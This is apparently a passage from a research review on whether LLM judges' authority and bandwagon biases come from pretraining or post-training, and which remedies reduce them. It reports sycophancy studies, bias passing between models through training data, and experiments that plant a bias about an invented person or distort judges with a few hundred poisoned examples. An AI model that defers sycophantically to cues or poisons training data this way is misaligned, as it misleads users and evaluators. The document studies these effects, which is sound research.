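One way to look for the source of a bias is to test a model before and after post-training. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3, T5 and Mistral on three human biases, but not on authority or bandwagon bias. One was the certainty effect, in which people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. Another was belief bias, judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable.

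The researchers measured the certainty effect by comparing how often a model chose the $3,000 when it was guaranteed and when both options were risky. The original GPT-3 chose it equally often in both cases. Two later versions with more tuning chose it 24 and 67 percentage points more often when it was guaranteed. For Mistral, this difference grew from 3 points before tuning to 29 after. The base models all scored close to zero on belief bias, and the tuned ones all scored clearly higher. Results were mixed for the third bias, in which a poor extra option makes a similar but better one more attractive.

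These results suggest that instruction tuning creates biases, but a base model can also score zero on a bias test because it doesn't follow the question. For example, a model that picks options at random shows no certainty effect. Tuning can also remove biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites earlier work in which intuitive biases of older GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

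### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, three of the same researchers later tested whether a tuned model's biases depend more on its base model or on its instruction data. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, and T5's developers had tuned it on Flan. The researchers trained each base model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. They scored the 12 resulting models on 32 biases, using Malberg and colleagues' tests for 30 of them.

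A model's 32 scores form its bias vector:

v = (v₁, v₂, …, v₃₂)

The distance between two vectors shows how much two models' biases differ. The researchers grouped the vectors by base model, then by instruction data, and used the silhouette score to see which grouping fitted better. For each model, the score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other models in its group and b is the average distance to the models in the other group. The grouping's score is the average over all models. A score near 1 means two tight groups that are far apart, and a score near 0 means that models are hardly closer to their own group than to the other.

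| Grouping | 32 bias scores | 6,000 scores for single scenarios | Llama 2 and Mistral, single scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

The base model predicted a tuned model's biases slightly better than the instruction data did. On the 32 bias scores, two models with the same base were about 11% closer together than two with different bases, while two models with the same instruction data were about 4% closer than two with different data. An algorithm that searched for the best two groups of models without using any information about their training also scored 0.104, so the models don't form two sharp groups however one divides them.

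The last column shows a replication on six models that other teams had tuned from Llama 2 or Mistral. The pattern is the same, but six models are too few to confirm it. There are only ten ways to split them into two groups of three, so a random split would produce even a perfect grouping one time in ten, which is too often to pass the 5% significance test that the researchers used for their main result.

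OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so "pretraining" in this study means everything about a model before instruction tuning. The experiment therefore can't show that the text caused the difference, or which passages did. The researchers considered pretraining the same model on different corpora, which would have been a better test, but decided it would cost too much.

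The scores for individual biases are more informative than the groupings. The table shows belief bias, measured on logically valid arguments, next to the bandwagon effect. Each cell gives the scores for the three seeds.

| Base model and data | Belief bias | Bandwagon effect |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | 0.02, 0.27, −0.02 |
| OLMo, Flan | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 | 0.12, −0.01, 0.23 |
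| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.31 |
| T5, Flan | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 | −0.05, 0.05, 0.03 |

After tuning, all six OLMo models have negative belief-bias scores and all six T5 models have positive ones, whichever data they were tuned on. Before tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, so neither had much of this bias. Tuning brought the bias out, and the base model determined its direction. The researchers call the base model's contribution a latent bias, which they infer from the tuned models instead of measuring directly.

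The bandwagon effect doesn't follow this pattern. Grouped by pretrained model, its average is 0.10 for OLMo and 0.08 for T5. Grouped by tuning data, it is 0.12 for Tulu-2 and 0.06 for Flan. Both differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. OLMo tuned on Tulu-2, for example, scored 0.27 with one seed and −0.02 with another. Retraining also failed to reproduce the original T5 result. The version tuned by T5's developers scored 0.25, while the three versions retrained on a sample of the same data averaged 0.01. The study's conclusion about pretraining may hold for the 32 biases as a whole, but these results don't clearly support it for the bandwagon effect. The 32 biases didn't include authority bias, and the models were acting as managers, not judges.

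### Testing a model at each stage of training

A more direct method is to test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, come closest to testing authority bias this way. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Some questions followed a claim about the answer, for instance from a professor who specialised in the topic or a stranger who was usually wrong.

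The researchers measured how firmly a model held its answer and how far the claim moved it:

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and a claim pushes it by 1.5, so it switches. After post-training, its lead is 5 and the same claim pushes it by 3. The model now keeps its answer even though the push has doubled. Someone who counted only changed answers would conclude that post-training had made the model less deferential. This matters in practice because post-training multiplied the models' typical leads by two to twenty.

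In the base models, a claim from the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as a sentence that only mentioned the option. A professor's claim multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about 2.7 compared with a mere mention. In the released versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, this factor grew to between roughly 7 and 55. In Llama 3.1 and in Tülu 3, which starts from Llama's base model, it stayed about the same as in the base model.

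Post-training also left the ranking of sources almost unchanged. The researchers made ten comparisons between kinds of claim, and the base and released models agreed on which kind had more influence in 196 of 200 cases. In one comparison, a professor who "said" something had more influence than one who "insisted" on it. A model could have learned this from ordinary text, since writers often use "insisted" for claims that other people dispute.

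This is good evidence that some deference to experts arises before post-training. It is less clear how much this explains about judges, because the models were answering questions themselves and the main results include no majority claims. Simply mentioning an option had at least half the effect of the professor's claim, so a large part of that effect did not depend on expertise.

Yao and colleagues found a different origin for conceding to a user's objection in conversation. When a user replied that the answer didn't seem right, base models mostly kept their answers, while the post-trained models gave up correct answers more often. An endorsement in a judging prompt is more like the professor's claim than this pushback, so studies of sycophancy in conversation may give the wrong idea of where authority bias comes from.

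Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They tested base and tuned models from five families with seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a user's suggestion or a set of wrongly answered examples. In four families, the base model switched from the right answer to the suggested wrong one less than 4% as often as the tuned model. Llama's base model switched 11 times, and its tuned model about 5,950 times. In the fifth family, Qwen, the base model switched more often than the tuned model.

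These figures are counts, not rates, so a base model that got few questions right without the cue would have had few right answers to lose. Because the prompts used a format designed for tuned models, some of the difference may come from the base models' trouble with that format. None of the seven cues cited an expert or a majority. The user's suggestion, the cue most similar to an endorsement, showed up most clearly in the base models' internal states.

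Other studies of models' internal states also suggest that later training strengthens what pretraining has already produced. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) located the components of Llama 3.1 8B that carry a stated opinion. The strongest were already active in the base model, and their average effect more than doubled after tuning. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a sycophancy direction taken from an early checkpoint of OLMo-3 made the finished model more sycophantic, although directions from some neighbouring checkpoints had no clear effect.

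### A base model has read more than the web

Even a base model's bias may not come from ordinary web pages. Many developers finish pretraining with mid-training, which uses a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of data that can include instructions with answers and text written by other models. According to Gupta and colleagues, Qwen2.5's developers used earlier tuned Qwen models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, which might explain why its base model behaved so differently.

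Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, show how much this can matter. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models. Each model saw a short moral story and a verdict, such as that the action was wrong, which the researchers had written as if it were the model's own. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark. The researchers measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict after the opinion than after the neutral remark.

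For OLMo-3 7B, this difference was 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining. It rose to 59 points within 2,000 steps of mid-training, the stage that introduced instruction data. The K2-Horizon models showed the effect from the earliest checkpoint the researchers could test. Apertus 8B showed little of it until instruction tuning, which raised the difference from 10 points to 27. Someone who compared only OLMo-3's base and finished models would have attributed the whole effect to pretraining, though much of it probably came from text that resembles post-training data.

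Huang and Cai also found that most models already gave way before post-training. However, the base versions predicted very little about which moral questions would sway the finished model, while the checkpoint after preference training predicted most of this. If authority bias works similarly, pretraining could give a judge its general tendency to defer, and later training could determine which verdicts an expert can overturn.

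Even for sycophancy, the effect of each training stage depends on the test. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from base model to release in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. The table gives the range of scores across the three models, in percent.

| Test | Base | After instruction tuning | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a user's opinion | 71–72 | 80–92 | 92–94 |
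| Dropping a correct answer when challenged | 59–78 | 51–61 | 43–68 |
| Protecting a user's self-image | 41–53 | 75–84 | 74–87 |

Agreement with opinions was already common in the base models and grew with later training. Protecting a user's self-image increased mostly during instruction tuning. Dropping correct answers became less common, which seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' result on conversations, possibly because Yang and colleagues used longer written arguments, some of which appealed to authority or cited sources, while Yao and colleagues' simplest challenge gave no reason. Preference training, which many researchers blame for sycophancy, raised the score in only four of nine cases.

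### Teaching a judge to be biased

Zahraei and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that later training changes how models judge. They had models rate how persuasive short statements were on a scale from 1 to 7. One model gave a 1 to the claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 and a 6 to its denial, although neither sentence offered any evidence. Human raters gave both a 1.

The researchers measured this gap at three stages of Tülu 3's post-training. For claims involving misinformation, the average gap under one prompt was 2.44 points after instruction tuning, 3.29 after preference training and 3.14 after the final reinforcement learning stage. Preference training increased the gap under all four prompts, and for harmful claims too. But the comparison starts with the instruction-tuned model, so it doesn't show how much of the initial 2.44-point gap came from pretraining.

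A judge's bias toward its own beliefs is also different from deferring to an expert, though its explanations can make the two look alike. In 11% of the cases where judges gave a high score to a statement without evidence, they referred to a scientific consensus or expert opinion that the statement hadn't mentioned. In another 1%, they named specific studies or institutions. These explanations might suggest authority bias, but the judges had probably agreed with the statement first and added the authorities afterwards.

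The researchers then tried to create the bias by inventing a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik. After they trained OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising Anvik, its rating for the statement that Anvik is smart rose from 1 to 6. Training on 836 critical documents raised its rating for the statement that Anvik is a criminal from 1 to 7. The average changes were smaller, mostly between one and two points. Since Anvik doesn't exist, the higher ratings can't be explained by the statements being true.

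This shows that training text can cause a judge's bias, but it isn't strong evidence that such biases come from post-training. The documents were biographical, like many in pretraining data. The main difference from pretraining is that the model was trained on the favourable documents 40 times and the critical ones up to 500 times. Beliefs that a model learns from ordinary web text might affect its judgments in the same way.

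*BiasTrojan* found that a few hundred biased examples can distort a judge, but this doesn't show where ordinary judges got their biases. The Anvik experiment also illustrates why, since making models favor Soriel Anvik is no evidence that they favored Anvik beforehand.

Researchers could learn more by training some copies of a base model to favour answers that experts endorse and other copies to mark those answers down, with the same number of examples for each. If the first group learned much faster, the base model probably already leaned toward deferring to experts. If both learned equally fast, the result would only confirm that a few hundred examples can teach a model almost any preference.

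### How one model's bias can enter another's training

Post-training can also introduce a bias that began in another model's pretraining, because developers use language models to write and grade training data. Such a bias would first appear in the new model during post-training, even if it originated in web text.

Developers make reward models by training an existing language model on examples of preferred and rejected answers. For *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues trained one from Llama and one from Gemma, with identical data and settings. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama version gave relatively higher scores to words about freedom and achievement, and the Gemma version to words about love and relationships. The base models differed in the same way.

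More preference data narrowed this gap, but largely removing it took about 100,000 pairs of answers. Even then, a reward model built from Qwen still differed from those built from Llama and Gemma. This supports a pretraining origin more directly than swapping instruction data does, because reward models are a kind of judge. However, Llama and Gemma differ in more than their pretraining text, and the researchers started from instruction-tuned versions. A preference for certain words may also behave differently from deference to an expert.

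A judge can also learn preferences from another judge. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts favoured GPT-4's own answers far more than their quality justified.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), researchers trained a Llama model on answers that contained deliberate biases but had still received high scores from a judge. The model learned to imitate them. Its average score rose from 8.06 to 8.46 with 50 of these examples, and to about 8.85 with just 10 clean ones. A developer who looked only at the score would have seen an improvement in both cases and might not have noticed the bias spreading.

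Sometimes the training data contains no visible sign of the bias. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Blank and colleagues found that a teacher model's sycophancy passed to its students through preference data that was neutral on the subject. They tried to find the examples responsible with data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Removing up to 60,000 of the examples it identified had only a weak effect on sycophancy, although the same approach worked well for other behaviours.

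If authority bias spreads like this, researchers could search a model's post-training data for appeals to experts and find nothing unusual. But none of these studies tested whether a judge with authority or bandwagon bias passes it on to the models it helps train. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on verdicts from the same judge, adding random endorsements to the judge's prompts for only one copy. They could then check whether that copy defers more to endorsements when it acts as a judge.

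### An experiment that could decide the question

To learn whether the biases come from pretraining or later training, researchers would need to change the relevant text and keep everything else the same. They could start with a fully open model such as OLMo-3, whose developers have released its data, checkpoints and training recipe. They would find passages in which an expert or a majority endorses a claim, then move endorsements from claims the writers accept to claims they reject, until the writers accept endorsed claims no more often than similar unendorsed ones.

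The edited corpus would mention professors and surveys as often as before, but their support would no longer predict what the writer concludes. Deleting the passages would be easier, but it would remove much of what the model could learn about who is an expert in what. Training a second model on a corpus with the same number of unrelated edits would show whether editing alone changes the model. The researchers would also have to leave out text written by other models, because that text might reintroduce the bias.

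They would make the same edits to the post-training data and train models on all four combinations, with several seeds for each. They would then use the models as judges and attach endorsements at random to the better or the worse answer. The table shows the results expected under four explanations. The figures are invented, and each gives the increase, in percentage points, in how often a judge chooses an answer when someone endorses it.

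| Pretraining text | Post-training data | Only pretraining matters | Only later training matters | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Edited | Original | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Original | Edited | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Edited | Edited | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real results would probably fall between these columns. They might also differ for experts and majorities, so each would need its own set of edits. Editing only advertisements and product pages would test whether persuasive writing in particular causes the biases.

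Nobody appears to have run this experiment, but two papers tested similar filtering on other topics. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered hazardous biology out of a pretraining corpus, and the resulting model still had less knowledge of the subject after training on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other areas. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) filtered out discussion of AI and added positive examples of AI behaviour, but the difference between models with and without the filtering largely disappeared after post-training. Deference could follow either pattern, so researchers would need to test the base models as well as the finished judges.

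Editing only the mid-training data would take less compute. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that "Okay" opens 83% of the model-written reasoning examples in OLMo-3's mid-training mix. Editing the mix and retraining the model on 10 billion tokens changed which words prompted it to reason. Similar edits to endorsements could show whether late training data affects how much a model defers. But the model would already have been trained on trillions of tokens of unedited text, so if the edits made no difference, the bias could still have come from the web.

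## What reduces these biases, and what does that show about their source?

Removing a cue before the judge sees it eliminates its effect, along with any real evidence the cue carried. Changing the prompt or training the judge can also raise accuracy when a cue supports the wrong answer. But some of that gain comes from judges getting better at the task in general, and some may come from them learning to reject whatever a cue supports. None of these remedies shows whether the biases came from pretraining.

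### Removing the cue

If a prompt says that 85% of readers prefer answer A, the developer can delete that sentence before running the judge. The same works for authors' names, job titles and earlier reviewers' comments. Deleting these cues is safer than looking for signs of bias in the judge's explanations. In Marioriyad and colleagues' tests, for example, labels giving the author's age shifted some judges' verdicts considerably but almost never appeared in their explanations.

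Finding the cues may not be difficult, since GPT-4-Turbo identified every majority claim in Ye and colleagues' test. A developer could use one model to remove the cues and another to judge.

Citations are harder to remove because they are part of the answer. An answer that says a drug is safe in pregnancy and cites a large trial is more useful than one that only says so, and the grading criteria may require sources. A developer could instead have a separate tool check that each source exists and supports the claim, then give the judge the result.

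Removing an endorsement can also discard expertise. Suppose a judge is 70% confident in answer A, and a specialist who is right nine times out of ten prefers B. A judge that never sees the specialist's opinion will choose A, but by Bayes' rule, that opinion lowers the probability that A is better to about 21%. The developer can keep this evidence by running the judge without the specialist's opinion, then combining that opinion with the judge's result. This also avoids counting the opinion twice, but it requires a rough idea of how reliable the specialist is.

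### Changing the prompt

Wang and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt on their five judges:

- **Warnings.** The system prompt told the judge to make up its own mind before considering other people's opinions, and to check facts instead of trusting titles and citations.
- **Worked examples.** The judge saw five examples for each bias. Each contained a question, a cue, the correct answer and an explanation of why the cue shouldn't decide the matter.
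- **Self-reflection.** The prompt asked the judge to consider whether it was biased and to adjust if so. It named no particular bias, so a developer could use it without knowing which cues to expect.

The researchers tested these on one preference task, Truthy, and one factual task, chemistry. The table gives the judges' average accuracy. The cue always supported a wrong answer.

| | Majority claim, Truthy | Majority claim, chemistry | Authority cue, Truthy | Authority cue, chemistry |
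|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Cue, no remedy | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Cue and warnings | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Cue and worked examples | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Cue and self-reflection | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The paper's main figures are its largest average gains. On the preference task, warnings produced gains of 19 percentage points, worked examples 27 and self-reflection 10, all against majority claims. On the factual task, warnings produced gains of up to 14 points and self-reflection up to 16, both against authority cues, while worked examples gave inconsistent results.

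In the other two columns, the cue had hardly lowered accuracy, so there was little bias to remove. Worked examples still raised accuracy on Truthy by 14 points when an authority supported the wrong answer, taking it well above the score with no cue. The examples may have made the judges better at the task, or the judges may have learned that the endorsed answer is wrong, since it was wrong in the examples the paper prints and in every test question. A judge that always rejected the endorsed answer would get a perfect score on a task with two answers. Testing the same examples with no cue, and with a cue on the right answer, would distinguish these explanations.

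One judge, Llama 3.3, also distorts the average for worked examples in chemistry. With the examples, its score under a majority claim rose from 0.43 to 0.81, although it had scored only 0.35 without any cue. Neither resisting the majority nor rejecting one wrong option out of ten can explain that rise. The other four judges lost an average of 5 points.

Wang and colleagues conclude that self-reflection works especially well for reasoning models. In chemistry, however, it helped the two reasoning models and the three ordinary ones about equally, by roughly 16 points against authority cues and 8 points against majority claims.

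An older experiment shows how much wording can matter. Sumita and colleagues (2024) took two techniques for reducing bias in crowd workers and tested them on Koo and colleagues' benchmark. The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge chose the majority's supposed favourite both times.

| Addition to the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 21% |
| Give a reason for the choice | 37% | 17% |
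| Be aware of the bandwagon effect | 26% | 14% |
| Answer as most people would | 96% | 26% |

The researchers count the last instruction as a failure, but GPT-3.5 responded to it reasonably. If a model is asked what most people would choose and is also told what most people prefer, the second statement is excellent evidence for the answer. GPT-4 made surprisingly little use of it.

Warning a judge about bias can also make it less accurate when there is no cue to resist. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, gave debiasing prompts from earlier work to Qwen3-4B, a small model that had to choose between two answers. When no cue was present, the prompts lowered its accuracy from 66% to 41%. Guessing would give 50%, so many of its replies probably contained no usable answer.

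### Training a judge on misleading cues

Zhou and colleagues, who built JudgeBiasBench, also developed a method called bias-aware training. They started with pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. For authority bias, GPT-4o wrote an additional bad answer that looked plausible, contained a subtle error and relied heavily on authoritative references. For bandwagon bias, they added a majority claim for the worse answer, as in the benchmark. GPT-4o then checked each example, and the team discarded any in which the better answer no longer seemed better.

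Two PhD students examined 15 of the examples that were supposed to contain an authority cue and found that only 12 did.

Judges that write out a verdict trained in two stages. They first learned from reasoning written by GPT-4o, with 100 examples for each type of bias. Then, in reinforcement learning, they produced several verdicts for the same prompt. A correct verdict earned 1 point, a wrong one earned nothing, and a badly formatted reply lost half a point. Training made verdicts that scored above the group's average more likely.

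Judges that return only a score learned from a contrastive loss, a penalty that is small when the better answer scores well above all the others:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + Σ exp(s̃ᵢ/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the score of the better answer, s⁻ is the score of the original worse answer, and each s̃ᵢ is the score of an added bad answer. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences between scores. Suppose τ = 1, the better answer scores 2, the original worse answer scores 1, and an added bad answer full of references scores 2. The loss is then 0.86. If the judge lowers the added answer's score to 0, the loss falls to 0.41.

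The table compares this method with training on ordinary pairs, with figures given as percentages. The bias sensitivity rate is again the share of correct verdicts that become wrong when the bias is added, and JudgeBench is a separate test of accuracy.

| Judge | Training | Accuracy, no bias added | Accuracy, bias added | Bias sensitivity rate | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | Ordinary | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 53.4 |
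| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | Bias-aware | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scores | Ordinary | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scores | Bias-aware | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scores | Ordinary | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scores | Bias-aware | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 | 56.6 |

Bias-aware training cut the bias sensitivity rate by about half in the first judge and by more in the other two. The data seems to matter more than the form of the loss. Training the Qwen scoring judge on the same biased examples with a simpler loss still reduced its rate to 14.4%. These rates are averages over all the biases tested. There are no separate results for authority or majorities, and the scoring judges were not tested for bandwagon bias.

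The judges lost little ordinary accuracy. All three scored 2 to 4 points lower on JudgeBench, but the results on three other benchmarks were mixed. Adding more biased examples lowered accuracy further. With one biased pair for every four ordinary ones, the Qwen judge that writes verdicts agreed with people on 60.7% of the pairs in the RMB benchmark. With equal numbers, it agreed on 53.2% and was no more resistant to bias.

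After bias-aware training, all three judges were more accurate when the biasing features were added than when they weren't. A judge that ignored those features should do about equally well either way. Some of the difference could come from the rewriting, which may have made certain pairs easier. But in the training examples for both authority and bandwagon bias, the cue always supported a bad answer, so the judges could have learned to count a reference or a majority's support against an answer. The bias sensitivity rate can't detect this when the cue supports only the worse answer. Lukassen and colleagues found that recent judges already tend to mark down answers with citations, and this kind of training might make that worse.

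### Training with cues that are right half the time

Wang and colleagues' 2026 method, Epistemic Independence Training, avoids that lesson by making the cue uninformative. They trained Qwen3 models on two-option exam questions, each with a majority claim that supported the right answer half the time. A correct answer earned 1 point. When the majority was wrong, the model gained a bonus γ₁ for answering correctly and lost γ₁ for following the majority. When the majority was right, the model lost γ₂ for a wrong answer and got no bonus for a correct one.

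The researchers state that the best policy under this reward is to ignore the cue, but this depends on the size of the bonus and penalties. Suppose the model gives the majority's answer a probability p of being correct. Its expected rewards are

following the majority: p − (1 − p)γ₁

choosing the other answer: (1 − p)(1 + γ₁) − pγ₂

Following the majority gives a higher expected reward only if p / (1 − p) is greater than (1 + 2γ₁) / (1 + γ₂), where p is the model's confidence in the majority's answer. When γ₂ is twice γ₁, the threshold for p is 50%, which favors neither side. If γ₁ and γ₂ were both 0.5, the model would need to be more than 57% confident in the majority's answer for choosing it to be the better option, so the reward would train the model to distrust majorities slightly.

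The trained Qwen3-4B answered 83.3% of questions correctly when a cue supported the wrong answer, up from 70.1%. The validation results show that the model also became better at questions with no cue, so this increase doesn't by itself show greater independence. The table gives the validation results in percent. The effect of a cue is the accuracy when it supports the right answer minus the accuracy when it supports the wrong one.

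| Model | No cue | Majority right / wrong | Difference | Authority right / wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, before | 68.2 | 69.5 / 61.8 | 7.7 | 69.9 / 61.3 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, after | 77.1 | 75.6 / 71.7 | 3.9 | 74.7 / 74.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 66.2 | 71.3 / 63.3 | 8.0 | 69.5 / 60.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 80.8 | 78.3 / 68.7 | 9.6 | 89.4 / 74.0 | 15.4 |

In the smaller model, the effect of a majority claim halved and the effect of an authority cue disappeared, although training had included only majority claims. In the larger model, neither effect shrank, so there is no sign that it became more independent of cues. The apparent increases in these effects could be noise, because each accuracy was measured on 246 validation questions and has a margin of error of up to six points.

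*Treat Bias as Noise*, a version of the paper for ICML 2026, describes the goal as teaching models that cues are unreliable, rather than teaching them to follow or reject cues. This is sound when the cues are random, but a judge trained this way would probably also ignore a specialist who is right nine times out of ten. A more useful training set might include each source's track record in the prompt and make its endorsements as reliable as that record indicates. The judge could then earn the highest reward only by following reliable sources and ignoring unreliable ones.

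Consistency training has the same limitation. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), a teacher model sees a question alone, while a student sees it with a user's wrong suggestion and learns to respond as the teacher does. The paper tests sycophancy. The same method would also work for deference to experts and majorities, but it would teach the student to ignore them even when they know more than the teacher.

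### Does the judge still use good evidence?

A remedy may make a judge less likely to follow any endorsement, without making it better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. Suppose a judge follows 80% of correct endorsements and 40% of wrong ones, and a remedy lowers these figures to 20% and 10%. Wrong endorsements now mislead the judge less often, but it also ignores most of the correct ones. A remedy that lowered the figures to 75% and 10% would be much better.

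The best evidence on what reduces these biases comes from research on sycophancy. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) used 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly, adding a hesitant user's suggestion of the right answer to each. Models trained with the paper's method accepted 65% to 80% of these corrections, depending on the model. Simply training models to be sceptical of users can make them reject true information, according to the paper.

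Shapira and colleagues included similar questions in a test of system prompts that warned models against sycophancy. They found that sycophancy and useful updating tend to rise and fall together, so a drop in sycophancy may only mean that a model is less willing to change any answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports the same trade-off for several remedies, even when training targeted both behaviours at once. The two behaviours relied on overlapping neurons and attention heads, and their activation directions were partly aligned. Adjusting the directions to separate them helped only modestly, and the improvement varied between models.

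A remedy can also reduce the number of changed verdicts without weakening the cue's influence. Post-training made models hold their answers more firmly in Yao and colleagues' tests, and training that makes a judge better at the task probably does the same. The same shift toward the cued answer then overturns fewer verdicts. This is an improvement when the judge already strongly favors the correct answer, but it doesn't help when the judge is uncertain and the expert is wrong.

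### What the remedies show about origins

A bias that disappears when the prompt changes can still come from pretraining. A model that learned French from web pages still knows French when a prompt asks it to answer in English. Sumita and colleagues changed how often GPT-3.5 followed the majority from 26% to 96% of pairs by changing the instructions, without altering the model. This shows that instructions affected how the model used the majority claim, but it doesn't show what the model had learned about majorities or when it had learned it.

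Training does alter the model, but reducing a bias with a few thousand examples is no better evidence of where it came from. Brief training can override a habit whether it came from pretraining or later training. If a remedy is about equally likely to work in either case, its success is only weak evidence for one over the other.

Wang and colleagues' *Making Bias Non-Predictive* attributes the biases to models learning, during pretraining and alignment, that biasing cues go with positive feedback. Its method doesn't test this explanation, because making a cue worthless during training should weaken a model's reliance on it however that reliance began. Zhou and colleagues found that biases toward length, position and attractive formatting persisted across many judges, and take this as a sign that pretraining embedded these preferences deeply. But many judges have also been through similar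 post-training, which could produce the same persistent biases.

In the smaller Qwen3 model, training on majority claims also removed the effect of authority cues. The two biases might share a cause, or the model might have learned to disregard any added sentence about the answer. The second explanation fits the larger model's result, since the same training made that model much less sensitive to irrelevant remarks. Either way, the smaller model's result doesn't show when it acquired the biases.

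Researchers could learn a little more by checking how long a remedy lasts. They could train a judge until majority claims no longer affect it, then continue training on text that contains no such claims. If the bias returned, that would show the remedy had only suppressed it. But a bias from preference training might return just as one from pretraining might, so researchers would still have to change the original training data to find the source.
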